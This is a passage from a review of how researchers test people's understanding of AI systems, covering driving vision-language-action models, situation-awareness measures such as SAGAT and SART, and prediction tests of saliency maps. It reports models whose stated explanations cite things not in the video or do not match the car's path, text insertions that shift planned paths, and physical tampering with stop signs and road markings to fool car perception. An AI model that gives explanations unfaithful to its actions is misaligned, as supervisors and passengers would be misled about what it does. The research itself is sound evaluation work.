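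The experiment also found that the models' answers were incomplete, as they seldom mentioned damage to an image unless the question did. Several models could often identify the damage when asked about it directly, and LLaVA-1.5 picked the right kind of weather damage in over 60% of cases. When a question mentioned damage, some models became more willing to answer that they could not tell. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by about 13 points when the question referred to a failed camera. A passenger who doesn't know that the camera has failed has no reason to mention it when asking a question.

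These models are old. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested six somewhat newer ones, all small and freely available, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial systems. They asked yes-or-no questions about photographs of clear-weather scenes, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, then repeated the questions after adding artificial fog, rain or snow to the photographs. On average, the answer changed only 29.2% of the time, ranging from 13.4% for the least responsive model to 39.3% for the most responsive.

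A model should not change every answer when the weather changes, because fog changes the right answer about headlights but not about whether a pedestrian is present. The model that changed its answers most often had below-average accuracy on the weather questions. All six models did better at night than on clear days, which Gangisetty and colleagues attribute to the cautious answer usually being correct at night. One model answered only 36.6% of the clear-day questions correctly, mainly because it kept recommending unnecessary precautions. In failed cases, the researchers found models justifying their answers with wet roads that were not in the image, and giving confident driving advice when there was no image at all.

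### Stated reasons and the path the car takes

Vision-language-action models, a newer kind of model, produce both an explanation and a path for the car. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 pairs of explanations and paths from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, and 43 of those cited something that the video did not support. In one, the car was to keep its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path, which leaves 74 of the 150 that both fitted the scene and described what the car was about to do.

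The sample was chosen for variety, so the figure of half is not an estimate for ordinary driving. Explanations were reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another car and in 16 of 42 lane changes. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

Checking an explanation against the video tests whether it is true of the world, not whether it is sound. The vehicle in the wrong lane could exist only in the text, or it could be an accurate report of a mistake that also affected the path, which a supervisor would very much want to know about. Telling these apart requires an experiment on the model itself.

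In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) let a model write its explanation, altered the text, and had the model recalculate the path from the same images. As a control, they also reworded the text without changing its meaning. The percentages below are the change in the path from altering the text, minus the change from rewording it, divided by the change from blanking the cameras. All three models in the table were tested on the same recorded drives.

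| Model | Text deleted | Text rewritten to state a different decision | Path ended on the side the original text named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text described well where the car would go, but replacing the stated decision changed the path less than deleting the text did. The text's influence on the path therefore probably explains little of the agreement between them. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, which could shape both the text and the path. By contrast, Alpamayo-1.5's path responded to the meaning of the text more than the other models' paths did, but it ended up on the stated side less than half the time.

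That last figure may exaggerate the problem. Manalu and colleagues checked whether the path ended to the left or right of where the car started, so a car that nudges left on a road bending right would still count as going right. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks worked better when they took the lanes into account, and the mismatch rate based on their human labels was 26%. They used a different sample and excluded unreliable explanations, so the true rate for Alpamayo is uncertain, but it is clearly not close to zero.

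Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a model called ORION in *VLADriveBench*. They work for Uber AV Labs, so this is also a developer's view. ORION's stated intention to speed up or slow down usually matched what it did. But when the researchers inserted a text that made the car plan a shorter path, the text's meaning was not what caused the change. Shuffling its words into nonsense had almost the same effect (0.43 metres shorter on average, against 0.44), and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres.

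Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of text. Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car in the way on an empty simulated street, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than it would have without the text. The inserted explanation described the street falsely, but it was a cause of the braking. They caution that the simulator's images differ from the ones the model was trained on, which probably made the cameras influence the model less and the text influence it more.

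Results were more encouraging when Manalu and colleagues erased real objects that the explanations had named, such as a stopped truck. The new explanations no longer mentioned them, so the text evidently depended on the images. Still, the new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text. Developers are trying to close this gap by rewarding agreement between text and path during training or by flagging mismatches while the car drives, as *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes. Rewarding agreement alone might produce more models like AutoVLA, whose text fits the path but has little to do with how the model chose it.

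### What passengers ask

Most of these explanations answer a question an engineer thought of. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) let people ask their own questions. Seventeen licensed drivers watched six 30-second videos, including crashes and near-crashes, from what they believed was a self-driving car. After each video, they could type questions to the car, and a hidden researcher replied. The drivers asked more than 300 questions in total.

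| What people wanted to know | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings and the car's condition | 15.5% | "Was the light green when you turned?" |
| Whether their idea of what happened was right | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Why the car had not acted differently | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
| What would happen after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
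| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |

Some of these questions are about the scene model, such as whether the car had detected another car trying to merge. Molaei and colleagues think that a car could answer them easily because it already has the information. That is reasonable for a car that keeps a list of tracked objects, but an end-to-end network might need a separate output to answer, and the answer would then have the same fidelity problem as the screen. Questions about how often the car detects road signs are harder still, because they require a record of past performance, which a picture of the current scene doesn't contain.

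People also wanted a conversation, asking three or four follow-up questions for each main one. In a second study, the researchers showed 83 new participants videos of only crashes and near-crashes to test whether conversation improved understanding. One group saw only the videos, one also read an account of each event, one could also question a chatbot, and one had both the account and the chatbot. The median score on a quiz about the events was 57 for the videos alone, 58 for the videos with the chatbot, and 65 in each of the two groups that read the account.

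The chatbot on its own helped so little partly because only 42% of that group's questions were directly about what had happened. The rest were mostly about self-driving cars in general. The chatbot's answers were about 95% accurate for questions about the events, but only 61% accurate for the others. It ran on a version of GPT-3. A current model would have more general knowledge about self-driving cars, but it would still need data from the particular car to answer questions about that car's sensors.

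The quiz measured knowledge of the road. It could not measure anything about a machine's perception because no machine was driving. The videos came from a study of human drivers, and both the hidden researcher and the chatbot based their answers on experts' notes about the footage. In one exchange, a participant asked why communicating with a server took priority over what was happening outside the car. The participant had understood the explanation and asked a sensible question about it, but there was no server, and the explanation had most likely reworded a human driver's distraction to suit a machine.

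## Testing understanding by pausing and asking questions

A quiz at the end of a drive tests what people remember of it, along with anything they worked out too late to use. To find out what someone knew at a particular moment, researchers can stop the task then and ask. The standard method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a freeze-probe test that Endsley published in 1988 for use in simulators. When the task stops, the screens go blank and the person answers factual questions with known answers.

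### How a freeze-probe test works

Suppose researchers want to test a safety operator in a simulated self-driving car. They would go through these steps:

1. They list what the operator needs to know. Endsley's method for this, goal-directed task analysis, starts with the main goals of the job and divides them into smaller ones. It then lists the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires. To decide whether to brake for a pedestrian, the operator needs to know where the pedestrian is, whether she is heading for the car's lane and whether the car will brake by itself.
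2. They write questions at Endsley's three levels, such as "Where is the nearest pedestrian?" (perception), "Is she giving way to the car?" (comprehension) and "Will she be in the car's lane three seconds from now?" (projection).
3. They choose random moments for the pauses and do not announce them.
4. At each pause they freeze the simulation and blank the displays, so that the operator has to answer from what she already knows.
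5. They ask a few questions picked at random from the list, because asking all of them would take too long.
6. They compare her answers with the simulator's log for that instant. For anything the log does not contain, experts with full knowledge of the situation supply the correct answer.
7. They restart the simulation, repeat the procedure at the next pause and report a separate score for each level.

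According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, SAGAT detects differences between experimental conditions better when researchers ask questions at random times than when they ask them all at the end. The paper also recommends questions that are clear, relevant to the operator's awareness and easy to mark right or wrong. "How dangerous is this junction?" would not meet the last requirement, because it has no factually correct answer.

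Writing good questions takes a lot of work, and questions written for one task seldom suit another. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a systematic review, found five studies of SAGAT's measurement properties but could not combine their results because the questions differed. SAGAT is therefore more a procedure than a fixed test, and a score of 80% in one experiment may mean something different from 80% in another.

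Researchers also have to check people's answers against the system's log from the exact moment of the pause. In Tempe, the bicycle's predicted path changed within a tenth of a second. If the log were off by that much, the researchers would mark a correct answer about the path as wrong.

### Rating one's own awareness

It is much easier to ask people how aware they were. The usual questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990. After the task, people rate ten aspects of the situation from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and the ratings add up to three components:

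- Demand (D) is how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
- Supply (S) is how alert the person was, how much she concentrated, how widely she spread her attention and how much mental capacity she had to spare.
- Understanding (U) is how much information she received, how good it was and how familiar the situation was.

The score is SART = U − (D − S), which can range from −14 to 46.

None of the ten ratings depends on whether the person was right. Two imaginary operators might both give ratings that add up to 15 for understanding and 20 for supply. The first notices a cyclist swerving between parked cars and rates demand at 15, so her score is 15 − (15 − 20) = 20. The second never sees the cyclist, finds the same drive easy and rates demand at 6. His score is 15 − (6 − 20) = 29, nine points higher than hers because he missed the cyclist.

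The main objection to self-ratings is that people can't report what they don't know they missed. Studies that used both self-ratings and factual questions support this objection. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies. Some of the studies found a moderate correlation between SART and factual questions, but most found no significant correlation. In one study, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers to factual questions but less accurate. People may also rate their awareness more highly after a task that went well, regardless of what they knew during it.

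In some studies, SART scores also rose with workload ratings. This is odd because the formula subtracts demand, but people who are working hard may also rate their concentration highly.

Self-ratings are easy to collect, don't interrupt the task and can be used after a drive on a real road. They also measure how well informed a person feels, which may influence whether she keeps checking the road. But they can't show whether an explanation has given her a correct idea of the scene model.

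### Asking without a pause

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) uses factual questions but leaves the task running and the displays on. The experimenter asks one question at a time, and the operator can put it off until she is ready. The experimenter records whether she answers correctly and how long she takes. The reasoning is that someone with good awareness either knows the answer or knows where to find it quickly.

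Endsley has objected that people tested with SPAM can look up the answers, and that those who postpone questions until they are less busy will be tested mostly in quiet moments. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, so an operator who answers slowly may be well informed but busy.

Looking up answers is less of a problem if the purpose is to test an explanation. If a car has a screen showing the objects it has detected, a question about those objects tests whether the operator can find and read the right icon when the screen is on, and whether she had already taken it in when the screen is blank. A remote operator with half a minute to decide may only need to find the information, but a driver with two seconds needs to know it already.

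### Objections to the pause

Many researchers worry that freezing a task disturbs it. In a 2021 review, Endsley found that none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for harm to performance or workload had detected any, whereas six of the 15 that checked SPAM had. Other reviews nevertheless call SAGAT intrusive. Moens and colleagues think the reviewers mean different things by "intrusive". Some considered only performance and workload, while others were concerned that a pause might change what people are aware of or disrupt safety-critical work. Pausing may therefore be unacceptable on a motorway even if it does no measurable harm in a simulator.

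A pause can also change what people pay attention to afterwards. Someone who has just answered a question about cyclists will probably look out for cyclists when the drive resumes. Asking about a wide range of things makes it harder to prepare for the next pause but doesn't remove the problem, so it would be sensible to compare scores from the first pause with scores from later ones.

Another objection is that people may have known something but forgotten it by the time they hear the question. If so, those with better working memory should score higher, but Endsley's review found no support for this. Her finding is more reassuring for a few questions asked immediately than for a long questionnaire about the class, position and predicted path of every nearby object.

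The best-known evidence for SAGAT is how often it detects a difference that researchers had reason to expect, such as one between two displays. It did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. Among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, the figure was 94%.

These numbers probably make SAGAT look better than it is. Endsley invented the technique and also wrote the reviews from which Moens and colleagues took most of the evidence for it. To count as using SAGAT "as intended", a study needed an adequate sample, among other things, and leaving out small studies would raise the detection rate of almost any measure. Studies that find the expected difference are also easier to publish. And the SAGAT and SPAM figures come from different sets of experiments, some of which may have tested for larger differences than others.

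There is less evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the answers to different questions agree, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low agreement matters less here than it would for a personality questionnaire, because someone who knows where a cyclist is may not know the speed limit. But a total score can hide which of these things a person knew, which is a good reason to report results by level or by question.

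Moens and colleagues still recommend SAGAT as current best practice, which seems right for simulator experiments because the alternatives have worse problems. However, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) write in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that operational testing has no standard way of measuring situation awareness, even though systems under test commonly have to maintain or improve it.

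### Questions about the machine

Most SAGAT questions are about the situation as a whole. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, adapt the three levels to the behaviour of an AI system:

- Level 1 covers what the system did or is doing, including the information it received and the decisions it made.
- Level 2 covers why it did so and how this relates to its goals.
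- Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar situation and what would have to change for it to do something else.

They treat knowledge of the machine as one part of situation awareness and propose testing it with a SAGAT-like procedure. As before, researchers begin by working out what each person needs to know. (A related model called SAT starts instead from what the machine could disclose about itself.)

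The framework's main example is a rover that searches another planet for water, using a camera and image-recognition software to classify rocks. An engineer monitors the rover's condition and a scientist monitors its research, so they need different explanations and should get different questions. While the rover drives between two sites, the researchers might stop the simulation and ask the engineer how much charge the battery has (level 1), how much power the rover needs to reach the next site (level 2), and whether it has enough to get there and do its work (level 3).

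None of these sample questions is about what the rover has perceived, but the framework can include such questions at level 1, where the contents of a scene model belong. The table applies the framework to the Tempe crash, with the pause 2.6 seconds before impact.

| Level | Question about the road | Correct answer | Question about the machine | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is crossing the road ahead? | A woman pushing a bicycle | What class has the car given the object ahead? | Bicycle |
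| 2 | Is she giving way to the car? | No | Why is the car not braking? | Its scene model has a stationary object outside its lane |
| 3 | Where will she be in two seconds? | In the car's lane | Will the car brake within the next second? | No |

If the researchers combined all six answers into one score, an attentive operator who knew the road but not the machine would get 50%, and the score would not show which of the two the operator knew.

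Questions at level 2 are the hardest to mark. The investigators in Tempe could learn from the software's records why the car did not brake. With an end-to-end network, researchers would first have to find the reason by experiment, for example by erasing objects from the images. They could not use the car's own text explanation as the correct answer, since it might be wrong.

Level 1 questions also need careful wording, because "Has the car registered the cyclist?" reveals that there is a cyclist. One solution is to blank the car's display but show the operator a plain picture of the road with numbered objects, and ask which of them are in the scene model. In the usual procedure, people have to remember the road as well. Showing it to them means that a wrong answer can only come from a mistaken belief about the machine, not from failing to notice the cyclist. The picture should also have numbers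 on a few empty places, in case the machine has registered something that isn't there.

### Scoring answers about detections

In a hypothetical test, a researcher pauses a simulated drive and shows an operator 20 numbered objects. The machine has detected 14 of them and missed 6. For each object, the operator answers "registered" or "not registered".

An operator who assumes that the machine detects everything will answer "registered" all 20 times and be right 14 times, or 70%. Like the passenger who just names what is outside the window, he gets a score equal to the machine's detection rate without knowing anything about the machine.

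To avoid this, researchers can score the detected and missed objects separately, using measures from signal detection theory. They need two proportions:

- The hit rate, H, is the number of detected objects that the operator calls "registered", divided by the number of detected objects.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of missed objects that the operator calls "registered", divided by the number of missed objects.

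"False alarm" here refers to the operator's mistake of crediting the machine with something it has missed, and has nothing to do with hazards that the machine wrongly registers. Two summary scores follow from these proportions:

- Balanced accuracy = (H + (1 − F)) ÷ 2
- d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the operator's scores on the two groups of objects, so each group counts equally regardless of size. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The result, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is 0 for an operator who cannot tell detected from missed objects, and grows as she gets better at telling them apart.

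| Operator | "Registered" for the 14 detected | "Registered" for the 6 missed | Simple accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the machine detects everything | 14 | 6 | 70% | 50% | No information |
| Has some idea of what it misses | 10 | 2 | 70% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Assumes the machine detects nothing | 0 | 0 | 30% | 50% | No information |

The first two operators have the same simple accuracy, but only the second knows anything about this machine. The first is right on all 14 detected objects and wrong on all 6 missed ones, so their balanced accuracy is 50%. The third operator, who distrusts the machine completely, also scores 50%.

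d′ can't be calculated for the first and third operators, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction is to add half an answer to each count of "registered" answers and one to each total. For the first operator, this changes H to 14.5/15 and F to 6.5/7, giving a d′ of 0.37, which suggests he could tell the two groups apart slightly. But d′ is above zero only because one group has 14 objects and the other has 6. When someone has given the same answer to every question, it is safer to report that than a corrected d′.

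With enough questions, d′ can show when a low balanced accuracy reflects a bias toward one answer. An operator with a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.85 has a balanced accuracy of only about 57%, but her d′ is about 1.0, like that of the second operator in the table. She can tell detected from missed objects equally well but is much readier to answer "registered". A reminder that the machine misses things may help her more than a better display would.

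All of these scores are unreliable if the machine makes few errors during the test. With six missed objects, an operator who flips a coin for each answer has an 11% chance of getting at least five right. With 20 missed objects, the chance of getting at least 17 right, a similar share, is about 0.1%. A test on an ordinary drive may contain so few errors that no scoring formula would be reliable.

Researchers therefore have to select drives on which errors occurred or add errors in a simulator. They should also include objects that the machine detects but a person cannot see. Adding errors may leave participants thinking the machine fails far more often than it does, so researchers should tell them the real failure rate before they supervise such a machine outside the experiment.

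### Experiments with a robot teammate

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) followed an early version of Sanneman and Shah's framework to test what people knew about a software robot in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. The robot collected wood and stone and made tools while its human partner built a house. The robot chose each action with a small decision tree and used another tree to infer what its partner was doing.

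In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions, in random order. They could always see the game from both players' viewpoints. In one condition they had no further help. In another, they also saw short phrases giving the outputs of the robot's decision trees, such as "Mine Cobblestone". In the third, they saw the trees themselves, with the active branches highlighted.

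Play stopped every two minutes for multiple-choice questions, three at each level. Level 1 questions were about the current state of the game, such as how much wood was in a shared chest. At level 2, participants decided whether statements about the robot were true, for instance that it took the amount of wood in the chest into account. At level 3, they predicted what the robot would do next or identified what conditions would make it mine cobblestone.

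| Level | Short phrases compared with no explanation | Decision trees compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2 | Higher scores (p < 0.05) | Higher scores (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | No significant difference reported | Higher scores (p < 0.05) |

The level 1 result makes sense, because people could already see what both players were doing. At level 2, the trees also did better than the phrases (p < 0.05). Level 2 is partly a test of reading and memory, since the trees displayed the facts that the statements were about, and people without them often had to guess. Level 3 is stronger evidence of understanding, because participants had to apply the tree to a situation that had not yet arisen.

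The explanations were also about as accurate as explanations can be, because the screen showed the same trees the robot used, which Paleja and colleagues had designed by hand. A car's display rarely has that advantage. The regular two-minute interval was a weakness, because participants could soon anticipate the next pause.

The experiment has a larger gap on the question of what a machine perceives. The robot had direct access to the game's data about its partner's position and materials, so it had little opportunity to misperceive anything. It still had to infer what its partner was doing, and could have been wrong. But the level 1 question was "What is the human currently doing?", and none of the questions were about what the robot had inferred. A participant who assumed that the robot was always right about its partner would have lost no marks.

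In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 played the game with the robot. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each built an 89-piece house with the robot three times, once under each condition, and believed the robot was a different one each time. The researchers measured how long the team took. Half of the participants saw only how the robot chose its actions, and the other half also saw what it inferred about them.

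Everyone had first built the house alone, and their times fell into two clusters. Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices, although even the novices knew the game. Novices finished sooner with the short phrases than with no explanation or with the decision trees (p < 0.05 for both), and the trees were no better for them than no explanation. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one (p < 0.05). They were also slower if they saw the robot's inferences about them as well as its choice of actions (p < 0.05).

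The researchers suggest that the trees overloaded the novices. They think the experts already had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so reading about it only distracted them. This is plausible, but participants' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers also based the split into experts and novices on looking at the data, and the resulting groups were small, so both findings need repeating.

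The experiment also doesn't show that knowing more about the robot made anyone faster or slower, because Paleja and colleagues did not test the players' awareness, to avoid interrupting them. They assumed that each explanation affected awareness as it had in the first experiment, where people only had to watch. But a player busy building a house may hardly have looked at the tree. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance, so build times are a poor substitute for questions about the robot.

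Participants' opinions of the robot did not match the build times either. Experts and novices gave similar ratings. On average, they judged the robot more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with a decision tree, even though the trees had not helped the novices and explanations had slowed the experts down.

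## Testing understanding by asking for predictions

People who understand a machine should be able to predict what it will do in a situation they haven't seen before. In a prediction test, researchers describe or show such a situation, ask people what the machine will do, and compare their answers with what it does. Machine-learning researchers call a model "simulatable" if people can predict its behaviour.

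Questions at the third level of a freeze-probe test are also predictions. But a prediction test has no task to interrupt, so researchers can use photographs or short clips and ask many questions in one sitting. They can ask about detection, action or failure:

| Test | What the person sees | Example question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A new scene | Will the car register the cyclist behind the van? | The scene model |
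| Action | A new scene | Will the car slow down? | The car's behaviour |
| Failure | A new scene, sometimes with the machine's output | Is the car right about what is ahead? | The scene model compared with the scene |
| Counterfactual | A scene, the machine's response and one change | Would the car still stop if the cyclist were on foot? | A second run with the change made |
| Failure identification | A failure that has already happened | Why did the robot stop, and what would get it going again? | A diagnosis of the fault |

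The counterfactual test takes the most work because researchers have to make the change and run the machine again. The record of the Tempe crash can't show whether the software would have settled on "pedestrian" if the woman hadn't had a bicycle with her. With photographs, researchers can make the change by covering parts of the image. *One Explanation is Not Enough (2020)* describes an experiment in which people predicted how a classifier would respond to a new set of visible patches.

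An example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) shows why the extra work can be worthwhile. A language model answers that dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will then expect it to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct. A car that explains a stop with "there is a cyclist in my lane" could mislead a passenger in the same way if it stops for only some cyclists.

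### Scores and controls

The usual score is the accuracy of people who had the explanation minus the accuracy of people who did not. If people predict correctly 68% of the time with a display and 60% of the time without it, the display's score is 8 percentage points. The 68% alone would be hard to interpret, because people can often answer correctly just from knowing the road.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined four controls that earlier experiments had lacked or used only in part:

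1. The test cases are different from the cases that come with explanations. Otherwise the explanation may give away the answer, for instance by including the model's predicted probability.
2. People also make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations.
3. The test has a balance of cases that the model gets right and wrong, so nobody can do well by giving the true answer each time. For a car, this means including scenes in which it and a sensible human would act differently.
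4. Everyone has to answer every question. If people could skip the hard ones, an explanation that applied to only a few easy cases would look better than it was.

The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. They predicted the output of software that judged whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation and reported 20 comparisons, grouping the same answers first by type of data and then by type of test.

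Only two of the gains were statistically significant. One was an 11-point gain on the income data with LIME, which lists the inputs that most influenced an output. The other was a gain of almost 10 points in the counterfactual test with explanations that showed the most similar known case. One gain in 20 would be expected to reach significance by chance, so this is weak evidence for either method. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped in the counterfactual test.

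The students also predicted the same cases twice, always without explanations first. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that people may improve through practice, so they assigned each participant to only one condition. The two-step design has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, and researchers still use it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to language models' explanations of their own answers.

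### Drivers and altered objects

Drivers' predictions matter most when a car is about to make a mistake. In *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) surveyed 100 American car owners about scenes in which someone had tampered with a stop sign or a road surface to disturb a car's perception. They did not tell the owners about the tampering.

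Participants first looked at pictures of altered and unaltered scenes. They rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the sign or lane lines were recognisable, that a self-driving car would detect them, and that a human or the car would drive safely there. They noticed the difference between the pictures and gave the altered ones lower ratings. They also had less faith in the car than in human drivers. Even so, on the altered pictures they rated the car above the neutral point of 4 on average, so on balance they expected it to cope. They were more doubtful about the altered stop sign than about the altered road.

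These ratings are weaker evidence than scored predictions. The questions were about self-driving cars in general, so Zhang and colleagues could not check the answers against a particular car's record. They infer that people overestimated the cars from earlier research showing that such tampering can work.

Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives lasting about 11 seconds. In one, the car left its lane and hit a lorry. Of the 43 people who watched it, 28 described some fault or confusion in the AI, and 19 said specifically that it had misread the lane lines. Several thought the marks on the road were ice.

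In the other drive, the car failed to recognise the stop sign and overshot it. Of the 57 viewers, 54 wrote that the car had stopped at the sign, and 13 wrote that it had not stopped or that a human had intervened. The counts overlap because the researchers could assign several themes to one answer. Only three viewers mentioned a problem with the sign. Zhang and colleagues point out that human drivers often overshoot stop signs. Viewers who saw nothing unusual in the car's behaviour had little reason to wonder what it had detected.

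The participants also described the information they would need in order to take over safely:

| Information wanted | After the crash (43 people) | After the stop sign (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | 34 | 19 |
| The reason for the car's decision | 20 | 11 |
| An explanation of the error | 18 | 8 |
| A request to take over | 11 | Not among the main themes |
| An explicit mention of the stop sign | Not applicable | 20 |

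Another 25 of the 57 gave answers suggesting that they did not understand why a driver would need to take over at all.

Some of these requests would be hard to meet. A car that has missed a stop sign has no sign in its scene model, so it can't report the miss, although it might be able to report uncertainty. It could more easily announce each sign it does detect. One participant wanted a message such as "stop sign approaching" to show people that the car had detected the sign. An attentive driver could then also notice when the message didn't appear.

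### Saliency maps

The main prediction tests of saliency maps are from 2020 to 2022 and used image classifiers that are now old.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results. Half of them also saw saliency maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph itself. People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045). The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points.

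The paper gives two different sets of accuracy figures for the network's errors. They fit together if the figures in the results are for everyone and those in the conclusion are only for people who saw maps. On that reading, the figures for people without maps follow by subtraction:

| Photographs | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|
| Animal present and reported (6) | 80% | 79% |
| Animal present but missed (4) | 44% | 30% |
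| Animal absent but reported (4) | 49% | 45% |

The maps therefore seem to have helped only with the network's errors, and mostly with missed animals. Even with maps, people did worse on the errors than they would have by flipping a coin. Across both groups, participants expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%.

These results by type of photograph call for caution because the researchers did not fully balance the order of the photographs and used very few of each type. They also included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal. Someone who always predicted that the network would report an animal would have been right on 10 of the 14 photographs (71%), which is better than either group's average.

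Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants what the network was sensitive to. When participants saw maps, 84% of the features they named were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% without maps. A classifier can also respond to brightness or contrast, which are spread over the whole image, and the researchers suggest that maps may draw attention away from such properties.

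Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of saliency map with 1,150 participants recruited online. Each person studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any explanation, and did this three times. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of the parts of the image that stand out to the eye, regardless of the classifier. The researchers included this control group to check whether any highlighting makes people pay more attention.

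The classifier for huskies and wolves had learned to rely on backgrounds such as snow and grass. Another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that look alike to non-experts, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Best of the six saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% |
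| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The best maps clearly helped with the first two tasks, but none of the six helped with the fox task. The researchers attribute this to the maps showing where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A bright patch on the snow behind a wolf is informative even to someone who has never thought about backgrounds, but one on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the ear's shape, colour or size mattered. Their measurements support this explanation, as the highlighted regions were most alike in the fox task, but three tasks can't rule out the effect of other differences between the tasks.

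A saliency map of the woman in Tempe would have had the same limitation. Colin and colleagues found that maps that scored well on a common fidelity measure were often among the least helpful. The measure is based on how much the classifier's score drops when researchers remove the highlighted pixels, so a map can score well even if it means nothing to a person.

(Colin and colleagues divide accuracy with maps by accuracy without them, instead of subtracting. Their best score of 1.34 therefore means 34% more correct predictions, which here is about 21 percentage points.)

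*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can recognise a classifier's errors from its explanations. In one experiment, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four saliency maps, each for a different species, without the species' names. They had to choose which species the classifier had picked and which was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time for each choice.

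| | Found the classifier's choice | Found the correct species |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier was right | 69% | 71% |
| Classifier was wrong | 54% | 26% |

When the classifier was wrong, people could often tell what it had chosen but did no better than chance at finding the right species. In a separate task that showed one map at a time, they accepted 72% of correct predictions and 67% of wrong ones. The maps were in view during the tests, so people's scores at identifying the classifier's choice partly reflect how well they could read a map. Kim and colleagues had no group without maps, because people without maps would have had nothing to base a choice on.

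*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or even made it worse. The maps helped more often when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output, than when people had to classify the image themselves. In tasks about the AI, they usually helped only when the AI was wrong, which matches the pattern in the cat and horse experiment.

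Newer work has not settled the matter, partly because it often measures something other than prediction. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes a small study of experts in which people who also had saliency maps got 81.7% of their own decisions right, against 75% without the maps (p = 0.09). The participants did not have to predict what the model would do. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a study in which 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and made them trust the classifier. These ratings don't measure whether the students could have predicted the classifier's next answer.

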